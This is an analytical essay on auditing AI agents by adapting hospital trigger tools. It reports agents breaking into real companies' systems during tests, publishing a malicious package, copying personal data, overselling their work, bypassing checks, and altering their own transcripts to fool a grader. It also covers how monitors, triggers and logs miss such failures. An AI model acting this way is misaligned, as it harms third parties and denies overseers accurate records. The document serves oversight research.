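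Even the 50% depends on a model's judgement of what went wrong. Three models tagged signals in each conversation, such as user frustration or an unstated assumption by the AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels from a short report of those signals. The published agreement figures compare one model labeller with another rather than with people, and nobody could ask the users whether they had got what they wanted.

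The most common pattern among the failures was the "walkaway", in which a user leaves without a resolution and without complaining. A transcript would look much the same if the user got a partly useful answer and left to finish the job alone, or if the user was satisfied but the labeller had misunderstood the request.

The labeller found a failure in 63% of all conversations, which seems high even for the models used, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 one-message conversations and generated new answers with four later models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models.

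The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but users had no chance to respond to the new answers in these conversations. The re-run is therefore good evidence that failures have become rarer, at least by this labeller's standards, but almost no evidence about whether users notice them. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own answers alongside those of other models.

The starting rate of 41.7% also casts doubt on the main count. If 41.7% of all one-message conversations in the large sample failed, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed for the overall rate to reach 63%. Perhaps the 2,000 conversations were unusually easy, or the labelling changed between the two analyses. Otherwise, the labeller found fault with nearly every longer conversation, and the 50% includes many problems that users might not have considered failures.

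In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used more recent conversations, up to July 2025, to study which users react when something goes wrong. They had a model rate each user's skill with AI as minimal, low, moderate or high. Their percentages work out as follows for every 100 conversations with users rated minimal and every 100 with users rated high.

| Per 100 conversations | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
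|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 24 | 64 |
| Only visible failures | 3 | 38 |
| Only invisible failures | 21 | 14 |
| Both | under 1 | 12 |

The most fluent users had 2.7 times as many conversations with a failure as the least fluent, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But they had about 13 times as many conversations in which every failure was visible. A company that judged its product by complaints would therefore wrongly conclude that beginners had almost no trouble.

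Part of this difference comes from how the model rated fluency. It gave higher ratings to users who refined the AI's output over several turns and lower ratings to those who accepted it passively, so a user who objected to a mistake was more likely to be rated highly, regardless of their actual experience. The study still supports the more modest conclusion that complaints come disproportionately from people who engage critically with the output.

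Neither study measures failures by agents. These may be harder to notice than chat failures, because a chat user can read the whole answer, while an agent may do most of its work in tool calls that its user never opens. But visible failures in the first study were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can check whether the code works. It is hard to know which effect is larger without reading agent transcripts.

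### What reviewers have found in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, comes closer to the question. A model judge read 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. The judge found severe overselling, in which an agent seriously misrepresented the state of its work, in 1.8% of sessions. It found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakened or bypassed a check on its work without permission, in 1.9%.

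One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review that the agents could break. The 1.9% figure may not hold for other groups of developers.

These rates also include failures that users noticed. In one severe case, an agent recorded a list of product decisions and attributed them to the user, who had never answered any of its questions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A trigger review would need to separate cases like this from failures that users didn't mention.

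The data for such a comparison may already exist. Tang and colleagues also took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, but counted a failure only where the developer objected. Agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes in their full dataset, so developers do catch many of them. Matching the two studies' findings session by session would show how often developers don't object to a false report. This would be similar to the Linköping search for each adverse event in the hospital's reporting system.

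Judging by the Transluce rates, false reports are common enough to study by random sampling. At a rate of 1.8%, an auditor who read ten transcripts every two weeks, as the Global Trigger Tool prescribes, would see about five cases of severe overselling a year. Even at the rate in Anthropic's July set, the same auditor would wait an average of 90 years to see a break-in. Finding failures that rare requires searching every available transcript, as in Anthropic's wider scan, or using a much richer set of records.

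### The study that is still missing

No published study seems to have applied a full trigger-tool design to the logs of deployed agents. Such a study would follow the hospital procedure on a random sample of real runs, check whether users or automated systems had already flagged each confirmed failure, and read some transcripts in which no trigger fired. Anthropic's scan had the two-stage review but covered the wrong kind of runs for this purpose. OpenAI and Transluce examined real work, but their models read the sessions without first using triggers to select them.

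*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) comes close to providing a list of triggers. It suggests reading transcripts of test runs that encountered tool errors, nearly reached a step limit, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. It presents these as ways to choose informative transcripts, alongside random sampling. To get a failure rate, an auditor would still have to measure how often each sign pointed to a real failure and how many failures showed none of these signs.

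Medicine has also begun to adapt the morbidity and mortality conference, where clinicians discuss cases that went badly, for use with AI. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a form on which a clinician records what the AI produced, what a safe output would have been, and how the problem was discovered. Investigators then add details such as the model version and audit logs. This could explain a known failure far better than a trigger review would, but the process starts when a clinician notices and reports a problem.

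## Deciding what counts as a failure and which transcripts to search

Before drawing a sample, auditors have to agree on what counts as a failure. Suppose an agent frees up disk space by deleting a folder of old log files that it had no permission to touch, and nobody needs the files again. A hospital-style audit, which counts harm, would record nothing, but an audit that counts errors would record a failure. If most agent errors turn out to be harmless, the two audits could report very different failure rates for the same runs.

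### Counting harm or counting errors

Griffin and Resar chose to count only harm. They describe errors as failures in the process of care that are often unconnected to any injury, and cite research in which 90 to 95% of reported errors caused no harm to patients. A hospital that counted every error could improve its figures by eliminating harmless slips while injuring as many patients as before. Griffin and Resar also expected injuries to hold doctors' and managers' attention and lead them to change how the hospital works instead of blaming individuals.

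They left preventability out for a different reason. Doctors keep finding ways to prevent injuries that once seemed unavoidable, so a rate that covered only preventable harm would change meaning over the years. The problem would be worse for agents, because developers release new models every few months. If auditors excused every failure the current model could not have avoided, they would have to redefine failure with each release.

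Counting only harm suits hospitals partly because a patient's chart continues after treatment, so an injury usually appears in the same record as the treatment that caused it. A transcript records the agent's work and ends when the task ends, so it may not include damage discovered weeks later in a customer's accounts or on another company's server.

Anthropic had this difficulty when it tested a monitor on the run in which its research model broke into a company's application. The monitor flagged passages where the model wrote about the harm, but none of the model's commands or their results. Anthropic thinks this may be because it is hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone.

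A rule that counts only harm also misses warnings. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests for similar problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it found various faults in the set-up of its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which tests run. Models had used these faults, but had not compromised any outside system. An audit that counted only harm would have reported no failures, even though a faulty set-up had also let Claude reach three real companies.

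Counting every error has the opposite weakness. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, searched 6,390 test transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and failures characteristic of particular models. This broad search suited its purpose, because a refusal or a broken tool can spoil a test of what a model can do. In ordinary work, however, an agent may mistype a command, read the error message and correct itself at the next step. It would be reasonable to ignore errors that the agent corrected before the run ended, as long as it stayed within its permissions and affected nobody else.

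Auditors also need a rule for things the agent failed to do. The Global Trigger Tool does not count harm from omissions. Griffin and Resar give the example of a patient who has a stroke after doctors failed to treat high blood pressure properly. The tool does count a stroke from bleeding in the brain after doctors gave the patient blood thinners. The same rule would exclude tests that an agent never ran and warnings that it never passed on. Omissions should be easier to establish for agents than for doctors, because the transcript normally contains the instructions the agent was supposed to follow.

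For agents, it makes sense to count both harm and errors and report them separately. The harm rate is closer to what users care about, but auditors will often lack the evidence to measure it when they first read a transcript. Errors are more common and easier to see at that point, so even a small sample can give a useful rate.

Auditors can also use the hospital tool's 30-day delay. Hospital reviewers may consult records of earlier and later admissions. An agent auditor could return to each case after a month and check whether anyone had reversed the agent's change, asked for support or started another run to repair the damage.

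### An illustrative severity scale

The hospital's categories E to I describe bodily injuries, so they do not apply directly to agents. The following scale only illustrates what could replace them.

| Grade | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave a false report, with no known damage | It reports that all tests passed, but it never ran them |
| 2 | Went beyond its permission, with no known damage | Told to use only a test database, it logs in to the live one and changes nothing |
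| 3 | Caused damage that someone later undid | It deletes a live table, and staff restore it from a backup |
| 4 | Caused lasting damage to the user or a third party | It publishes another company's customer records |

Grades 3 and 4 roughly match what hospitals count as harm, while grades 1 and 2 are closer to the categories of harmless error that Griffin and Resar dropped from the medication index. An auditor could therefore use the share of runs in grades 3 and 4 as the harm rate, and the share in all four grades as the error rate. A run in which the agent fails at its task and honestly reports the failure gets no grade.

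Each run would receive the highest grade that the evidence supports, along with the date of that evidence. A false report that a backup works is grade 1 on the day of the run. If the user loses a month of data three weeks later because no backup exists, the grade rises to 4.

Reviewers need a separate rule for copied data. During its attack on a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, 433 by its own count. A reviewer who looked only for broken systems might choose grade 2, but grade 4 seems more accurate because nobody can undo the copying of personal data.

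In July, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to a database. In September, it added that the model had also modified records and deleted a user account. Initial severity grades will often be too low, because the first reading seldom uncovers all the damage.

### Recording what happened separately from why

Anthropic's explanation of these incidents changed even more than its description of the damage. On 30 July, Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. On this view, the test set-up was mainly at fault, and Claude had reasonably assumed that the real systems it reached were part of the exercise.

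By 31 August, Anthropic had added two model failures to the operational one. The models might have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic concluded that the runs did show misaligned behaviour, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

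Experiments on the transcripts undermined Claude's account. For the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model the result of each tool call without its context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. In this experiment, the model's stated belief was a poor predictor of its actions.

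Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack it. In replays of its run, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's system. A notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% of replays to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

Auditors using a form with a single box for "cause" would have classed the July incidents as set-up faults, then had to reclassify them in September. A count of "model failures" alone would have risen from zero to three without any new events. It is safer to count events by what the agent did and record the explanation in a separate part of the form.

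The factual part would list the agent's actions, the systems affected, the limits in its instructions, the known effects and what it told the user. The second part would list possible causes, with the evidence for each and the date of the judgement. It should allow several causes, since a faulty set-up and a reckless model can both contribute to an incident. It should also include the agent's own explanation, recorded as something the agent wrote rather than as an established motive.

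The hospital tool also separates these questions. Reviewers must decide whether medical care contributed to an injury, but not whether anyone made a mistake. Likewise, an auditor of agents would need to establish that the agent's actions contributed to the damage before counting it as harm, but could investigate the reason for those actions later.

It may help to complete the factual part before reading the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of actions in the malicious package run when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Auditors should still read the reasoning, because in the research model's run it contained the only passages the monitor flagged.

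The September verdict may change again. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and it describes its evidence from inside the models as weak. It has also given METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

### How the July search missed an incident

Even with a clear definition of failure, reviewers will miss failures in transcripts outside the sampling frame. Anthropic's July review was meant to cover every cybersecurity test run in which Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on a search by AI agents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these only in August, while assembling files for METR.

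The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible to complete. The model tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

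The model then looked beyond its target and found a third party's machine. It found a password there, gained administrator access, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model reached its token limit.

The figure of 141,006 runs was only the number Anthropic had found, though in July it seemed to be the size of the whole group at risk. A search that builds a sampling frame can miss runs, just as a trigger can, and the auditors' later estimates will not include the runs it missed.

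In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office rightly asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no further incidents. Any audit report should state the period, models and types of test it covers before giving a failure rate.

Anthropic found the gap by luck, but auditors can look for such gaps deliberately by comparing their transcripts with a second list of runs, compiled for another purpose. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, used a similar check when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript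 of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. At first, they received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can show how the attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it. OpenAI later searched for any contact with the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. This wider set let METR estimate that more than 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

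Auditors should also sample from runs that ended badly. Griffin and Resar allow hospitals to sample from a list of discharges only if it includes patients who died. They also require each record to be closed. An auditor who took "closed" to mean "the agent finished its task" would have excluded the January run, which ran out of tokens, and the malicious package run, which timed out. A better rule is to include every run that has stopped, whatever the reason.

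If a hospital cannot locate a selected record, Griffin and Resar tell reviewers to take the next one on the random list. This does little harm if records go missing by chance. But an agent's transcript may be missing because the run crashed or because the agent damaged the system that stored it. Auditors can still draw a replacement, but they should count the missing transcripts and try to find out why they are missing.

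### Transcripts that nobody kept or that auditors cannot read

Some runs never produce a stored transcript, so searching transcripts can't find their failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published assessment of its own risks, discusses one such case under the heading "The Agent That Deleted the Jobs". It involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically. Agents that employees run on their own machines, or through tools they built themselves, are especially likely to escape logging.

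A company may also store transcripts without reviewing them. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's July incidents all occurred in a part of its operations where monitoring covered only 0.2% of activity. A random sample of that size would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six runs. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them later.

A much larger stream went unmonitored between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats continued unfiltered for eleven months. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes this to a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off both the blocking and the tags that mark conversations for review. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, did not cover this stream.

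Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff read 62 that it tagged as high-risk, excluding deliberate safety tests. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. The conversations were mostly open-ended chats, not agent runs, but they show why auditors should not build a sampling frame from a company's list of monitored systems. The failures most likely to have escaped automated flags are in the streams missing from that list.

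If a coding agent assigns testing to a subagent, the coding agent's transcript may contain only the subagent's summary. An auditor who reads "all tests passed" there cannot tell whether the subagent ran the tests. The frame therefore has to include subagent logs, as Anthropic's wider search did. For an audit based on a random sample, the simplest solution is to treat the main agent and all its subagents as one run. Otherwise, a task divided among twenty subagents would count as twenty-one runs and would be more likely to be selected.

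Retention limits conflict with the hospital practice of waiting for harm to appear. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A hospital reviewer would just be starting on a patient's record when that period ended. The January break-in was discovered after about seven months, which was possible because it happened in Anthropic's own tests. Auditors who face a 30-day limit could sample transcripts every week and ask permission to keep the selected ones longer.

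Other customers use an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's responses. According to *Covered models*, Anthropic offers this option to eligible organisations that use Fable models in internal business applications, as an interim step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data.

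Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that the monitoring data remains in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers also set their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November. OpenAI is testing a similar design, in which it receives a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or responses behind it.

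Such a signal could serve as the first stage of a two-stage review, but someone has to read the transcript in the second stage, and in these arrangements that will usually have to be the customer. A bank could audit the agents it uses, for example, but the AI company could not draw a random sample across all its customers. Fifty companies might then each see the same failure as an isolated mistake, with nobody noticing that they all had it. These systems are also designed mainly to detect misuse, so they may give no signal when an agent misreports ordinary work.

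An audit report should state how many runs had transcripts the auditors could not read. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, auditors can read the transcripts of 80,000, and 2% of those, or 1,600, contain a failure. If the failure rate in the other 20,000 runs could be anywhere from zero to 10%, the overall rate is between 1.6% and 3.6%. Reading more of the available transcripts would not narrow this range much.

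### When the transcript itself is wrong

A transcript may also not match what happened. In the collection that METR and Redwood Research examined, agents had altered parts of about 7% of some 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot, but their automated search missed several known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. They also could not rule out subtler changes, though they would have expected to see some of intermediate severity if agents had managed anything ambitious.

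The 7% applies to agents that took part in an extraordinary incident and should not be used to estimate the rate among ordinary coding agents. But no agent in METR's earlier list of 44 incidents had taken effective steps to erase evidence from its transcript. After the August finding, auditors can no longer assume that a stored transcript is accurate just because the company has not altered it.

The agents aimed to deceive an automated grader that they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts. An audit could create a similar incentive if its findings affected how developers scored or trained agents.

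More extensive tampering could defeat both stages of a trigger review. If a transcript records a passing test that never took place, a trigger that flags success claims made without a test run would not fire. A reviewer who opened the transcript would see the false result and accept the claim. Reading a random sample of untriggered transcripts would not help either, because those reviewers would rely on the same record.

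Ordinary gaps in transcripts are probably more common than tampering. Most of those that METR examined were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly for technical reasons. The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the main period.

Hospital charts have gaps too, as when a nurse does not record a fall. Requiring a closed record ensures that staff have finished the paperwork, not that they wrote everything down. But nurses, doctors, pharmacists and laboratories all contribute to a chart, so an event one of them leaves out may still appear in another's entry.

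A transcript normally offers a similar check, because the model writes the messages while the surrounding software records the tool calls and results. An auditor can compare the agent's claims with the software's record. If the agent can alter that record, the auditor needs evidence from somewhere else. For a sample of runs, including some that look faultless, auditors could compare the transcript with records that the agent cannot write:

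- **Network logs** list the connections that a run made. Any outside connection from a test that should have had none needs an explanation. Anthropic accepts that both it and its contractor could have reviewed these logs more thoroughly.
- **Billing logs** show how much text the model processed. A charge without a matching transcript means that a record is missing, and a charge far too large for the stored text suggests a gap.
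- **Test server logs** show which tests ran and whether they passed.
- **Repository logs** show which project received a change. They would have exposed the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong copy of a project and reported "Done".
- **Database and cloud access logs** show which account read, changed or deleted data.
- **Records held by outside services**, such as a package registry's list of uploads, can reveal effects beyond the company's own systems.

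These records also have limits. A billing log can confirm how much text the model processed, but not that the stored text is accurate. Network logs may show that an agent contacted a server, but not what it sent.

They are also an independent check only while the agent has no control over them. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board's data by the time the company copied it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out. A company can reduce this risk by continuously copying its logs to storage that its agents have no permission to change.

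## Choosing triggers and testing them

Auditors need triggers that reduce the number of transcripts they have to read and catch more than the obvious disasters everyone already knows about. Hospitals have been testing triggers for more than twenty years, and their results show how unevenly a promising trigger can perform.

### What makes a hospital trigger useful

Many hospital triggers are signs that staff responded to harm. For example, the medication record shows when a nurse gives naloxone, an opioid antidote. Staff who don't report a complication because they see it as a normal part of care still give the antidote, order the scan or move the patient to intensive care.

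Some triggers are warning signs that may or may not have led to harm. Griffin and Resar list a blood sugar below 50 mg/dl as a trigger, but reviewers count an adverse event only if the patient had symptoms, such as shakiness or lethargy. Reviewers likewise look for bleeding when a test shows very slow clotting. A few triggers, such as an infection caught in hospital, are adverse events by definition.

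A trigger is more informative when it is unusual for that patient. Intensive care is often planned after an operation on the aorta but not after a knee replacement, so reviewers have to ask why a knee replacement patient went there. Some drugs have too many uses to be strong clues. Diphenhydramine treats allergic reactions to other drugs, but doctors also prescribe it for hay fever and as a sleep aid.

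### How often individual triggers are right

Brown and colleagues measured their predictive values, such as 53% for naloxone, at a single hospital. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 studies in which software searched for the triggers. The median positive predictive value was 40%, but the same trigger could perform well in one study and poorly in another.

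| Trigger | What it may indicate | Studies | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone | Too much of an opioid | 5 | 20% to 91% |
| Flumazenil | Too much of a sedative | 4 | 39% to 83% |
| Very low blood sugar | Too much insulin or a similar drug | 6 | 16% to 60% |
| Protamine | Too much of the blood thinner heparin | 4 | 0% to 60% |

Some of this variation comes from the thresholds researchers chose. For the clotting test, some studies counted any result above 4 and others only results of 6 or more. The studies also defined harm differently and covered different patients, with seven of the 11 set in children's or newborn care. A company that audits its agents therefore has to measure a trigger's predictive value itself, even if another company already has a value for an identical trigger.

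Only one of the 11 studies automated the whole process. In the others, software found the triggers and people interpreted them. Several US children's hospitals had software produce a nightly report from laboratory results. An analyst then read each patient's record and interviewed the staff, who could fill gaps in the record while their memories were fresh. An agent auditor who ran triggers every night could interview users in the same way.

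Two studies compared software with a manual trigger review to see what the software missed. In a Danish study, software that searched the text of patients' notes found 28 of 40 pressure ulcers and raised 22 false alarms. In a US study of 250 patients, the software found 46 of the 86 adverse events that the manual review had found, across all types of event. It found all five blood clots, 24 of 44 drug injuries and neither of the two pressure ulcers.

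The numbers are small, and the manual review was itself the standard, so a real event that only the software found would have counted as a false alarm. Still, missing nearly half of the known events is a serious drawback, even if the software is faster. Musy and colleagues think that detecting every kind of harm will require software that can process free text and handle synonyms and negation. A simple search for "bleeding" would also match "no sign of bleeding".

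### Does a longer list work better?

*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. Studies that used the original Global Trigger Tool, which has 53 triggers, found adverse events in 7.2% to 35.1% of patients, compared with 2.9% to 28.0% for the original Harvard list, which has 18. The reviewers attribute the difference to the longer list, which seems plausible, but the studies took place in different hospitals and the ranges overlap a great deal.

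Two reviews reached opposite results on whether a longer trigger list produces more false alarms, so neither is a good reason to prefer a short list or a long one. The earlier review found a slightly better positive predictive value for the shorter Harvard list, 33.4% against 30.4% for the Global Trigger Tool. In the 2025 review, the averages were 43.9% for the Harvard list and 54.5% for the Global Trigger Tool, but the Harvard average comes from only three studies.

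The 2025 review also gives the Harvard list a specificity of 11.5%, which looks very poor. This figure comes from one Spanish study, which also reported that only 37.8% of patients without a trigger were unharmed. That would mean 62% of them had suffered an adverse event, yet the study found adverse events in just 11.9% of all its patients. The screening figures are consistent only if about 42% of the patients in the calculation had been harmed. They probably describe patients already selected for closer review, so they don't show how the list performs on ordinary records.

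Few researchers publish better evidence. Of the 100 studies, 34 reported a predictive value of any kind, and only about one in seven reported one for the tool as a whole. Values for individual triggers ranged from 0% to 100%. Eight studies rated a trigger medium to good if its value was above 20%, a modest standard, since nearly four in five flagged records could be false alarms.

When Griffin and Resar revised the Global Trigger Tool in 2009, they removed several triggers, mostly from the surgical module, that had not proved very useful in practice. They also added triggers for childbirth and encouraged hospitals to adapt the list. The tool's worksheet has a line marked "Other" for harm that reviewers find without a trigger. If the same kind of event keeps appearing on that line, the list probably needs a new trigger.

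### Triggers for agents

Auditors can use the hospital list to decide where to look in an agent's records. Some of the matching triggers already appear in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers from several AI testing organisations, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed several of its own practices to the guide.

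In the table below, "guide" marks triggers based on *Seven simple steps*. "Analogy" marks illustrative triggers derived from the hospital ones and apparently not tested in any published work.

| Hospital trigger | Agent trigger | What the reader checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote given | Someone reverts the agent's change or restores a backup within 30 days | Whether the agent caused a problem or the user had a change of mind | Analogy |
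| Readmission | Someone reopens the task or starts another run to repair the work | Whether the first run wrongly reported success | Analogy |
| Transfer to intensive care | A person stops the agent and takes over | What the agent did just before | Analogy |
| Operation differs from the one planned | The agent changes files or systems that the task did not mention | Whether it had permission | Analogy |
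| Abnormal laboratory value | The agent repeats a failed tool call without changing its approach | How it eventually got past the error | Guide |
| Abnormal laboratory value | The run succeeds in suspiciously few steps | Whether the agent skipped the work | Guide |
| Abnormal laboratory value | The run reaches or nearly reaches its token or step limit | What state the agent left things in | Guide |

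The list of triggers should also include an agent claiming success without running a test, which BOBA's mechanical rules can detect. This trigger has no close hospital counterpart, because the Global Trigger Tool mostly leaves out omissions.

Suspiciously short runs can point to real failures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. One task required the agent to run a paper's code and read a label off the resulting graph, but the agent searched the code for the label instead. Its answer could well be correct, and a grader that checked only the answer would then pass the run even though the agent had not reproduced anything.

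The first three triggers in the table fire only when a person reacts to the agent's work. The hospital triggers they are modeled on mostly avoid this weakness, because a patient who has had too much morphine gets visibly worse and staff respond. A developer who believes a false report about tests has no reason to revert the change, reopen the task or take over from the agent. These triggers can find failures that somebody noticed and did not report, but they will miss many that nobody noticed. The list also needs triggers that fire on what the agent did, even if nobody reacted to it.

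An audit needs incomplete runs. In the guide's worked example, the researchers remove these runs before starting, which is reasonable for checking whether a test was fair, but auditors should not copy that step.

### Rules, model scanners and the agent's reasoning

A fixed rule matches a definite pattern in the tool calls and their results, such as "permission denied" or a command that deletes a database table. It takes almost no compute to apply to every transcript and gives the same result every time. Rules can also cover sequences, such as an agent opening a file of passwords and later sending data to an outside address, even when neither step is suspicious alone. But rules cover only what their designers thought of, and an agent can often do the same thing with a different command.

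A model scanner is a language model that reads all or part of a transcript and answers a written question about it. It can recognise behaviour that takes many forms. The guide gives an example where this was needed. Agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and some turned out to have refused to do them. An initial search of the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models worded their refusals in varied ways, especially from one generation to the next.

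They then asked a model to sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. But refusals are fairly clear-cut, and a researcher labelled the comparison set directly, without a panel of graders, so this score is a poor guide to how well a scanner would detect something like a misleading summary.

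Scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, overlook things in the middle of a long one, or start doing the agent's task instead of assessing it. The guide recommends that scanners cite the relevant lines and that researchers retest the whole set-up whenever they change the model.

Auditors can also search the agent's written reasoning for signals, such as the word "hack" or a remark that the task looks like a test. These signals can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. But they work only if the agent describes its conduct accurately, in words that the rule or scanner detects, and the company has stored the reasoning.

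Triggers based on actions and outcomes should be more reliable because they don't depend on the agent recognising its mistake. A deleted table appears in the database log either way, just as a naloxone dose appears in the record whether or not the nurse recognises an adverse event. Anthropic's test of a monitor on the malicious package run supports this view, since the monitor flagged far more actions once it could no longer read the model's reasoning. That is only one run, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two kinds of trigger on a large set of transcripts.

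Alarming reasoning is a sensible trigger for review, but auditors should never rule out a transcript because the agent's reasoning sounds reassuring. Actions can also mislead, because an agent can disguise a command. The most dependable triggers are events in records that the agent cannot write, such as a backup being restored or a connection in the network log.

### How well transcript screens have performed

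Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to apply written rubrics to agents' transcripts, then had people check at least 30 flagged runs for each of three rubrics. Precision (also called positive predictive value) was 87% for broken instructions on one benchmark and 94% on another. It was 100% for a rubric that looked for a good behaviour, producing the required files before writing the report. The researchers checked only flagged runs, so these figures do not show how many cases the rubrics missed.

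A rubric can also have high precision without being a useful trigger. GPT-5 checked runs from three benchmarks for tool failures and found them nearly as often in successful runs as in unsuccessful ones.

| Benchmark | Unsuccessful runs with a tool failure | Successful runs with a tool failure |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 32% | 25% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing papers) | 90% | 84% |
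| SciCode (scientific programming) | 98% | 100% |

The SciCode rubric counted even a single tool error, so an auditor who used it as a trigger would read almost every transcript. The AssistantBench rubric required at least two consecutive failed attempts at the same action, with no change of approach, and it separated successful from unsuccessful runs a little better. An unsuccessful run is not necessarily a failure in the audit's sense, since the agent may have reported the problem honestly. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors should use repeated errors as triggers rather than single ones.

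Another rubric, which looked for obstacles in the environment such as a crashed browser, matched 56% of unsuccessful AssistantBench runs but only 2% of successful ones. That gap greatly overstates the rubric's power, because the rubric applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, and successful runs should hardly ever end that way. If a trigger's definition includes the outcome, auditors will learn very little from its excellent predictive value.

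Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did measure what their scanners missed. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests rather than misconduct by the agents, but both tasks involve finding rare problems in long transcripts. People graded 742 transcripts, including many that the scanners had not flagged, and the researchers adjusted the results to represent the full set of transcripts.

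| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken or missing tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |
| Answer exposed to the agent | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |

Given the same instructions, GPT-5.4 found about three-quarters of the tool problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about one-sixth. Neither model was better in every respect, so an auditor could not have chosen the right one by reputation. Newer models may well do better.

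Tool problems were the hardest to judge because failed commands are common and often harmless. On CORE-Bench, the designers had left out software packages on purpose, but the scanners weren't given this information. Judging by the published scores, only about one in six of GPT-5.4's tool-failure flags was right. Auditors could probably avoid some of these false alarms by telling the scanner what is normal for the task, just as a nurse knows which patients usually go to intensive care.

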